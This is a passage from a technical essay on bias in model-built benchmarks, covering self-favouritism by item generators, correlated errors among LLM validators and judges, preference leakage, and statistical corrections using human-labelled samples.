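However, running a program checks only what its author wrote it to check. The generated exploits missed 164 insecure solutions that the experts' exploits caught, mostly because they did not look for passwords stored as plain text. A model that omits a check when writing exploits might also omit the same precaution when writing code, and would then lose no points for it. In most of the missed cases, the pipeline had identified the weakness but discarded the exploit during refinement.

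To look for favouritism, the researchers built another 40 services with different models. Gemini 3 Pro took over GPT-5's role, and Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Codestral and Grok 4 wrote the sample services. Six other models helped build neither set. Because the two sets could differ in difficulty, the researchers plotted those six models' scores on both sets and fitted a straight line. If building a set gave models an advantage, the scores of that set's builders would fall to one side of the line. Neither set's builders fell systematically to one side, and the two sets ranked all 14 models similarly, with a Spearman's rho of 0.91 for the main score.

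The line is based on only six models, and von Arx and colleagues give no figure for how far the builders deviated from it. Five of the six are also related to a builder of GPT-5's set. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, did not help build that set, but Claude 4 Sonnet did. If related models share habits, the line is tilted towards GPT-5's set, which would hide an advantage for that set's builders and exaggerate one for the builders of Gemini's set. The result for the builders of Gemini's set is therefore more reassuring than the result for the builders of GPT-5's.

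### An answer key that two programs compute

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) kept the generators' answers out of its answer key. The benchmark asks whether a given version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement. For example, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1" in Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, because ">1" there means 2.0.0 or later, but models often answer that it does.

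Claude, GPT and Gemini each generated 60 of the 240 items, and the other 60 came from the official test suites of three package systems. Chen and Liu discarded the models' own answers and ran every question through two independently written programs. They kept an item only if both programs gave the same answer. A generator could still influence which questions were included, but not which answers counted as correct.

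The next table leaves out the official items and compares each model's accuracy on its own family's items with its accuracy on those from the other two families.

| Model | Own family's items | Other families' items | Own-family gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
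| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

None of the five positive gaps is statistically significant, but Gemini's negative one is (p = 0.02). Chen and Liu conclude that there is no significant self-favouritism.

Chen and Liu's test was too small to reliably detect a moderate advantage. With 60 own items and 120 others, the standard error of each gap is about 6.6 points, so a gap must exceed about 13 points to be significant. If a model's true advantage on its own items were six points, roughly the average that Yuan and colleagues found on self-written mathematics exams, the test would miss it about six times out of seven. Detecting it four times out of five would have required nearly 600 own items and 1,200 others.

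Gemini's result probably means that it wrote harder questions. If its items were 14 points harder than the other models' items and there were no favouritism, Gemini would have a gap of −14. The Claude and GPT models would have gaps of about +7, because Gemini's items make up half of their comparison set. The actual averages are not far from that, at +2.9 for the Claude models and +7.7 for the GPT models.

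### Separating difficulty from favouritism

A raw own-family gap therefore mixes two things: how easy the family's items are for everyone, and how much the family gains from having written them. When two models have each written a set of items and taken both sets, a double difference removes the difficulty:

double difference = ½ × [(A on A's items − A on B's items) − (B on A's items − B on B's items)]

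Suppose model A's items are e points easier than model B's for every model, and A and B each get a bonus on their own items, s points for A and t for B. A then scores e + s points higher on A's items than on B's, and B scores e − t points higher. Subtracting the second difference from the first cancels e and leaves s + t, and half of that is the average bonus.

| | A's items | B's items |
|---|---|---|
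| Model A | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 72 | 74 |

With these scores, A does 10 points better on its own items than on B's, and B does 2 points worse on A's items than on its own. The double difference is ½ × [10 − (−2)], or 6 points.

A's raw gap of 10 and B's of 2 do not prove that A gains more from its own items. If A's items are 4 points easier for everyone, each model has a bonus of 6. If the two sets are equally hard, the bonuses are 10 and 2. Scores from a third model, unrelated to A and B, can distinguish these cases, because the difference between its scores on the two sets estimates how much easier A's items are. The six uninvolved models in the AutoBaxBuilder experiment served this purpose.

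The method assumes that harder items lower every model's score by the same number of points. This assumption fails when one model is already close to 100%, or when a set is especially hard for one model for reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

With more than two families, averaging the raw gaps also cancels the effect of one family writing easier items, provided that every family wrote the same number of items and is weighted equally. Easy items raise their own family's gap and lower the others' by the same total. For SemVerBench, the three family averages of +2.9, +7.7 and −13.9 give a mean of −1.1. This shows no sign of a general advantage, although with so few items the true average could be several points higher or lower.

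### An average that hides large gaps

Even a sound average can hide large effects for individual models. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require tools such as databases and web services. The models connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard.

To create a task, one model pursues a goal using live tools, and a model from another family turns the record of a successful attempt into a list of checkpoints. One task, for example, is to retrieve a year of share prices for three companies. The model being tested works with recorded tool results, so that all models face the same conditions. A program checks whether the model's tool calls meet every checkpoint, and the model must succeed in all three attempts.

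Seventeen candidates came from families that had also written tasks, and their average own-family gap was +0.5 points. Kamiński and colleagues conclude there is no systematic self-preference, but point out that the average hides outliers. The next table shows the four largest gaps. Its last column gives the approximate number of tasks each family wrote, calculated from the published percentages.

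| Model | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Gap | Own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 | 46 |
| glm-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 | 114 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 | 30 |
| minimax-m3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 | 25 |

The two positive gaps are more than four times their standard errors, so they are almost certainly not noise. The two negative gaps are only about twice theirs and are based on 25 to 30 tasks, so among 17 models they could easily have arisen by chance. The average is close to zero partly because these less certain negative gaps offset the positive ones.

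The average also depends on whether each model or each model family counts once. Six of the 17 models are Qwen models, with a mean gap of −3.4. Counting each of the ten families once raises the average from +0.5 to about +2.0.

The large positive gaps could still come from easy tasks. Across all 24 models, the success rate was 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools and 13% on those that needed five or more. A family that wrote mostly short tasks could have a gap of 20 points or more without any favouritism. Kamiński and colleagues do not report how other models did on the GLM or GPT tasks, but they have released the verdict for every model on every task, so anyone could calculate the double difference.

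The scoring program could also favour relatives of the model that first solved the task, because it judges every candidate by rules that reflect that model's route to the goal. A candidate that calls a tool in a way the original model never did receives an error, even if the live tool would have answered. About 85% of the tool checkpoints accept only one tool. Annotators who reviewed one candidate's results disagreed with 230 of the 461 failure verdicts. A candidate that tends to work as the original model did would avoid many of these undeserved failures.

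Kamiński and colleagues also recalculated the ranking after excluding from each model's score the tasks written by its own family. The new ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.997 with the original, and the only substantial change was glm-5.1's fall from second place (50.3%) to third (46.4%). But this correction scores each model on a different set of tasks. If the GLM tasks were easy, excluding them would lower glm-5.1's score, while its rivals' scores would still include them. Comparing two models only on tasks that neither family wrote would avoid this problem.

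### Eight families in one test

BenchBench has far more data than SemVerBench. Zheng and colleagues had models write 16,669 items in nine sets, covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about what other people think. Most sets used six generators and ten candidates. The English computer science set used eight generators, each from a different family, and twelve candidates.

The published figures for that set allow a comparison between each family's raw gap and the difficulty of its items. The middle column of the next table shows how much higher the whole panel scored on a family's items than on the average of the other families' items. Subtracting this difference from the raw gap gives a rough estimate of how much the family gained by having written its own items.

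| Family | Own-family gap | Ease of its items | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

The estimate is rough because ease was measured only on items whose answers can be checked automatically, and because the panel includes the family's own candidates. It still accounts for Qwen3's negative gap, which arose because Qwen3 wrote the hardest items, but for only a third of Claude's. Something about Claude's items made them harder for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only Claude candidate, than for the others. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a family may write more trick questions or use less standard formats, and either could affect some candidates more than others.

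The eight raw gaps average −0.6, so there is again no general advantage. But the candidates answered about 88% of these items correctly, which leaves little room for an advantage to appear.

An own-family gap also cannot show whether the judge is biased. Across the nine sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the roughly 22% of replies that a program could not check. If it preferred the style of Gemini's replies, it would raise Gemini's score by a similar amount on every family's items, leaving the gap unchanged.

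### Items kept because a model failed them

Developers who want a hard benchmark often keep only the items that a particular model got wrong, which reverses the usual advantage by putting that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of a large pool correctly, and their errors are independent. If the developer keeps only the items that A failed, B will still answer 70% of them correctly, but A will score close to zero if it repeats its earlier answers.

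This problem was known before language models wrote benchmarks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered human-made test sets against 18 models. The filtered sets were harder, but the ranking of the models being tested depended heavily on which model was the filter. Filtering also selected too many items on which human annotators disagreed. In smaller experiments on tests that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model was disadvantaged most.

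Using several models to filter questions does not necessarily solve the problem. If a developer keeps every question that at least one of them answered wrongly, a model that failed many of those questions could be at a disadvantage against one that failed none.

Wrong keys become a serious problem when the developer filters a benchmark by keeping only the items that its own generator fails. In the earlier example, the generator's key is right on 80% of items, and its later answer matches the key on 90%. It fails the 10% where the two differ. The key is right on half of these and the later answer on the other half, so filtering raises the share of wrong keys from 20% to 50%. It also removes the items that gave the generator its advantage, those on which it repeats its own mistake, because its answers to them are marked correct.

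*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called ATAD. In many of its problems, the task is to find the sentence that does not belong in a passage. A "teacher" model writes a problem, an "orchestrator" checks that it is valid, and a "student" tries to solve it. The teacher writes harder versions until the student fails one, and that version enters the benchmark. In the main experiment, one model played all three roles.

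GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each generated a set of problems in this way, and each was tested on all four sets. The published scores cover the problems before and after filtering, so they show the filter's effect. Each figure below is a model's score on its own set minus its average score on the other three.

| Generator | Initial problems | Final problems |
|---|---|---|
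| GPT-4o | +7.7 | +22.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −6.1 | −19.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.9 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.0 | −8.8 |
| Average | +1.6 | −0.5 |

The raw gaps for GPT-4o and Gemini are large because their question sets differ in difficulty. All four models scored about 72% on GPT-4o's final set and between 43% and 48% on Gemini's. The double difference for this pair is about 0.1 points.

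The average fell from +1.6 to −0.5, as expected if the filter puts the generator at a disadvantage. Most of the fall comes from Llama, which ranked first of 12 candidates on its own initial problems and fourth on its final ones. With only four generators, a change this small could be due to chance.

The filter may have had little effect because it also keeps some problems that the student solved. If the teacher cannot produce a valid harder version, or the attempts run out, the last valid problem still enters the benchmark. GPT-4o later answered 72% of its own final problems correctly, so many of them were not problems it consistently got wrong. The orchestrator probably also helped by rejecting flawed problems. When Yoa and colleagues removed it from the GPT-4o pipeline, GPT-4o approved 38% of the resulting problems in a later review, compared with 87% of those from the full pipeline.

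Yoa and colleagues also introduce a Bias Index for model families and conclude that the choice of generator does not systematically favour any family. The averages above agree with that, but they combine two opposing effects. A generator could gain from its familiar wording and lose from the filter, and if these cancelled out, the averages would show little favouritism.

### Why the measured effects are small

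These studies found little favouritism partly because their tests were weak. SemVerBench could not reliably detect an advantage of six points, and the AutoBaxBuilder experiment compared only eight builders with six other models. Most of the studies report raw gaps, which can hide favouritism when a model family writes hard items. The results are stronger evidence against an advantage as large as Claude 3.5 Haiku's on its own mathematics exam than against one of a few points.

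The studies also mostly compare model families rather than single models. In BenchBench, GPT-5 mini wrote items that both GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini answered. A model is more likely to repeat its own mistakes than those of another model in its family, so a family average tends to understate the generator's advantage on its own items.

Using several generators explains why the rankings hardly changed, but not why the gaps were small. In DynamicMCPBench, GLM models generated only about 15% of the 750 tasks, so glm-5.1's 25.5-point gap raised its total score by just 3.9 points. The gap compares a model's score on its own items with its score on the other items, and it does not shrink when those come from more sources.

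Filtering is a better explanation for BenchBench, where a model acting as quality judge saw the question, the key and a sample of the candidates' answers, and flagged items that seemed ambiguous or wrongly keyed. When the generator's relatives agree with the key and most other candidates answer differently, the item gives the generator an advantage, but the judge also has good reason to flag it. The filter will miss mistakes that most candidates share, but those give the generator little advantage.

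Human annotators can also help keep favouritism out of the answer key. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand the motives of characters in picture stories. Grok and Gemini helped to build the items and also took the test, but human annotators chose the correct answers. On a measure that gives partial credit, Grok 4.1 Fast came first with 55.0% and Gemini 3 Flash second with 53.7%, just ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini with 53.1%. When only fully correct answers counted, Microsoft's Phi-4 came first, Gemini second and Grok fourth.

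This pattern gives little support to the idea that Grok and Gemini gained much from helping to build the items, but the ranking alone cannot rule it out, because both might have scored lower on items built with other models. Chung and colleagues ran a separate robustness analysis but caution that it "cannot rule out all such effects".

The case for computed answers is the strongest, because SemVerBench shows how much an answer key written by one of the tested models could have distorted the result. In a separate set of questions about Python packages, Chen and Liu included 26 unusual cases in which the version does satisfy the requirement. For example, version 2 satisfies "==2.0.*" because Python treats 2 as 2.0. GPT-5.1 wrongly answered no in all 26 cases, and Claude Opus correctly answered yes in all 26. If GPT-5.1's answers had been used as the key, GPT-5.1 would have scored 100% on these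 questions and Claude Opus 0%.

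## Using other models to validate the answers

Chen and Liu could compute SemVerBench's answers with two programs, and running an exploit shows whether a web service withstands it. Most questions can't be checked by running a program, and experts are expensive, so developers often have a second language model check the first one's answers, as AgentAtlas and Silencer both did. This check removes most wrong answers if the two models make different mistakes, but far fewer if they make the same ones.

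### What a second model lets through

Suppose a generator's answer key is wrong on 10% of items, each with one correct and three wrong options. A second model, also wrong on 10% of items, answers each one without seeing the key, and the developer keeps only the items on which the two agree. If the second model's errors are independent of the generator's, it is wrong on a tenth of the wrongly keyed items, and on a third of those it picks the same wrong option as the key. About 0.3% of the original items (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3) therefore pass the check with a wrong answer.

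Now suppose that the validating model is wrong on half of the wrongly keyed items and, when wrong, picks the same option as the key 60% of the time. It then confirms a wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, of all items, although its overall accuracy is unchanged. The last column of the next table adds a weaker model that is right on only 65% of items but errs independently.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors | Weaker, independent |
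|---|---|---|---|
| Items kept | 81% | 88% | 60% |
| Wrong answers confirmed, as a share of all items | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Wrong answers among the items kept | 0.4% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The model that shares the generator's errors agrees with it most often, so a developer who looked only at the agreement rate would choose the worst of the three checks. Checking with the weaker model leaves fewer errors in the answer key but removes 40% of the items, including many of the hard ones.

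The developer also has to exclude the second model from the ranking. The developer has deleted every item on which that model's answer differed from the key, so the model will score 100% if it gives the same answers when tested.

### How often models share mistakes

The 60% in the example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

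More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In the first dataset, two models' agreement on wrong answers was 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in one of them, but only 2.2 points higher if they came from the same company. Using the best model from another company as the checker may therefore add little independence.

The assumption that the second model errs on half of the bad items is also realistic. It implies a correlation of 0.44 between the two models' errors, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer.

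Kohli converts this correlation into an effective number of independent judges, a formula borrowed from survey statistics:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation r of 0.39, there are 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding judges cannot raise the number above 1/r, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports about two effective votes from 32 models on the same kind of task.

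Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it might seem. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People disagreed about many of the items, but that explains only part of the gap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones.

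The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one task and better on the other two, but a developer can't identify that judge without trusted answers.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three picked the better of two replies 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

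Errors in the reference labels could explain much of this pattern. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If each of the three judges disagrees with 8% of the labels and their own errors are independent, wrong labels on just under 5% of the pairs would produce the whole correlation of 0.56. Small models would often miss the correct answer on the mislabelled pairs, so their errors would correlate only weakly with those of the leading models.

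Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation barely moved. But the ten judges were five small models, each used with two prompts. They were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few more bad labels made little difference. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that on ImageNet-Hard, an image recognition test, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images flagged as mislabelled. Strong models may therefore be more independent than their measured correlations suggest.

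They still miss many errors. In the same study, two model judges checked image labels, and a label counted as wrong only if both rejected it. This method found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator had identified in part of ImageNet-Hard, but almost none of those in another benchmark, ImageNet-A. The share missed in ImageNet-Hard, about a third, is close to the 30% of wrong answers that the second model confirms in the example above.

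Even judges of different types can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for this kind of judging.

Mixing strong and weak models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

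### Judges that resemble the candidate

A second model often grades replies as well as checking the key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour candidates that think as they do. Nine open models decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered 8,707 exam questions correctly. The measure of similarity is how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

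similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). If they agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly choose different answers still count as similar.

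In tests by Goel and colleagues, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. This is partly because accurate candidates resemble good judges, but the correlation between similarity and score remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

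A judge can also mark down candidates for correctly answering questions that it gets wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly. Two candidates get all of those right, plus some that the judge gets wrong, so their true accuracies are 88% and 92%. They disagree with the judge only where they correct it, so it scores the 88% candidate at 96% and the 92% candidate at 92%, ranking the less accurate one higher.

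Real models are rarely ordered so neatly. When Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models against Llama 3 70B's answers, the ranking changed a great deal but did not reverse.

### Candidates trained on the judge's output

Some candidates resemble the judge because they learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which the judge is related to the model that wrote a candidate's training data. The two can be the same model, one can be a further-trained version of the other or have been trained on its output, or they can belong to the same family.

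In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. They used base models to reduce the chance that the students had already learned from another model's output. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two sets of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

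The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers:

leakage for one student = (win rate under its teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

The score for a pair of students is the mean of the two results. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, each student's average is 50% and the score is 20%. For evenly matched students, the score is therefore about equal to the change in win rate, in percentage points, when one teacher replaces the other as judge.

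| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards their students in most pairs. But the score cannot show which judge is biased, because it is positive even when only one of them is. Apart from ties, one student's win is the other's loss, so both halves of the score reflect the same disagreement between the two judges.

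Both large effects involve Gemini. The score for the GPT-4o and Llama pair is close to zero, whereas it would also be high if each model favoured its own student. A simpler explanation that fits the results is that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and Gemini's are different. If so, a candidate trained on GPT-4o's output would gain about as much from a Llama judge as from GPT-4o itself, although the two models come from different companies.

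Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and teacher, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer learned from the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer learned from the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
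| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Nearly all of the effect remained when an intermediate model learned from the judge and then wrote the student's training data. Such indirect links are hard to find, because a developer can train a model on a dataset that reflects the judge's tendencies without knowing that the judge had any part in it. The lowest figure may overstate how much the effect shrinks when the models are less closely related, because the judges in that case were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and less consistent judges would produce a smaller score anyway.

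Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' replies, but a small trained classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage.

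How the student learns also matters. The score was 5.2% in a variant where the large models chose the better of two responses for the student to learn from, instead of writing the responses themselves.

### A taste that models share

Replacing a judge with an unrelated model may not solve the problem, because there is little sign that judges favour their own text in particular. Żatuchin (2026) reports this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, using data from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, a person and five language models each described products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between the human description and each model's description, with each pair shown in both orders.

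Żatuchin separated three influences on how often a model-written text won: the writer's general success with all judges, the judge's general tendency to choose model-written text, and any extra tendency to choose its own, called the own-model premium. Because every model judged every other, the premium equals the average win rate when models judge their own texts minus the average when they judge one another's.

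| Texts | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Premium, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | not given | not given | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

The shared preference was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin estimates that the data had a 97% chance of revealing a premium of five points, but cannot show whether there was a premium of three points or less. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business.

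This result is compatible with the leakage experiment. Laurito's models compared model-written text with human text, where a general preference for model-written text dominates. In the leakage experiment, models wrote both replies, so that preference mostly cancelled out and smaller differences between the judges' preferences could decide the outcome. Żatuchin also cites several 2026 studies in which judges favoured other models from their own family by 3 to 12 points.

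Replacing the judge with an unrelated model can therefore remove the original judge's preference for its own style or family, but not a preference that all available judges share. A shared preference matters most when some candidates write more like a typical language model than others. Comparing scores from two model judges won't reveal this preference, because both will rank the same candidates too high.

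### A key copied from one of the competitors

A pipeline's rule for settling disagreements can favour one side even when no one has a preference. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examines a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and tax numbers, in customer-service texts. Two human annotators, A and B, had marked nearly all of its 24,939 texts. When they disagreed and no third person stepped in, the pipeline kept A's version in 98.7% of cases. This undocumented rule determined the answer key for about a tenth of the texts.

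The researchers then treated the two annotators' work as the output of two competing systems. They calculated F1 scores for each against the official key and against a new key that experts had made from scratch for 2,628 of the texts.

| Key | A's lead over B, in F1 points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Official | +2.83 | 1.57 to 4.01 |
| Expert | −0.12 | −1.15 to 0.92 |
| Official, only texts where it copied neither | −0.09 | −4.52 to 4.51 |

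A's lead disappears when A no longer contributes to the answer key. The main evidence is the comparison between the first two rows, where the leads differ by 2.95 points, with an interval of 1.97 to 3.87. The last row seems to confirm this, but it is much weaker evidence because it covers only 135 texts and its interval includes the original lead of 2.83 points.

The scored work came from people, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. But automated pipelines often use the same rule, and the generator's answer usually stands when the second model disagrees and nobody else decides. In Silencer, for example, the generator makes the final decision on its own key. A developer can check for the problem by counting how often the final key exactly matches each model's original answers. In Kulshreshtha's data, the official key matched A's work on 83.4% of the texts and B's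 on 76.1%, while the experts' key matched each on about 70.5%.

### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

People don't need to check every item to correct a biased score. They can check a random sample, measure how far the machine's verdicts are off, and adjust the score on the full set:

corrected score = machine score on the full set + (human score − machine score) on the sample

Suppose a model judge accepts 82% of a candidate's answers to 10,000 questions. On a random 200 of them, the judge accepts 81% and people accept 75%. The judge's rate on that sample is 6 points higher than people's, so the corrected score is 82 − 6, or 76%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause, as long as the sample is random and the human verdicts are right. But experts can disagree too, and those in Kulshreshtha's study disagreed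 with the official key on 22% of the texts they reviewed.

The size of the human-labelled sample limits how precise the correction can be. Dorner and colleagues show that adding machine verdicts is equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between human and machine verdicts on the candidate's answers. They also prove that r² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the candidate is right. In that case, 200 human labels give at most the precision of 400, even with millions of machine verdicts.

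The limit arises because a strong candidate makes few mistakes. If the candidate is wrong on 10% of questions, a judge that is also wrong on 10% gives as many wrong verdicts as the candidate gives wrong answers. The reduction in human labels needed is often much smaller than half. Suppose a candidate is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with people on 80% of the answers, but r² is only 0.11, so 200 human labels with the judge are about as informative as 224 without it.

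In tests on MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that right-or-wrong verdicts gave less than a twofold gain, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

When the key is faulty, the simple correction can make the estimate less precise than using the human-checked items alone. In the earlier example, the generator scores 90% on its own key and a better rival scores 69%, although their true scores are 80% and 85%. If the developer uses only 200 random items checked by people, the estimate of the rival's lead is 5 points, give or take 7. That is enough to show that the generator's 21-point lead is false, but showing that the rival is better would take about 440 items. Adding the machine-keyed items with the formula above widens the margin of error to nearly 10 points, because the correction is uncertain. Dorner and colleagues describe a version that gives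 less weight to poor machine labels and, with the best weight, never does worse than the human labels alone.

When questions have fixed answers, one checked sample works for every candidate, because a program can score each of them against both the old key and the corrected one. When replies are open-ended, people have to grade a sample of each candidate's replies. Using one candidate's correction for another takes less grading, but according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it biases the comparison unless the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both. A judge related to only one of the candidates will probably make different kinds of errors on each.

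Testers can also use a human-labelled sample to set a pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses one to estimate how often a judge flags bad replies and how often it flags good ones. If the judge flags 90% of bad replies and 5% of good ones, a candidate that fails on 10% of requests will have 13.5% of its replies flagged (0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%). A tester who wants to allow a 10% failure rate would therefore set the pass mark at 13.5% of replies flagged.

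Human labels can also reduce the bias towards a judge's students. Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already decided to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points. Neither telling the judge to avoid bias nor paraphrasing the replies helped, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

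The factor of two does not apply when the judge checks answers much better than the candidate produces them. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises from two to eight. A judge that can run code or read the source document may be that accurate even when the candidate is the stronger model.
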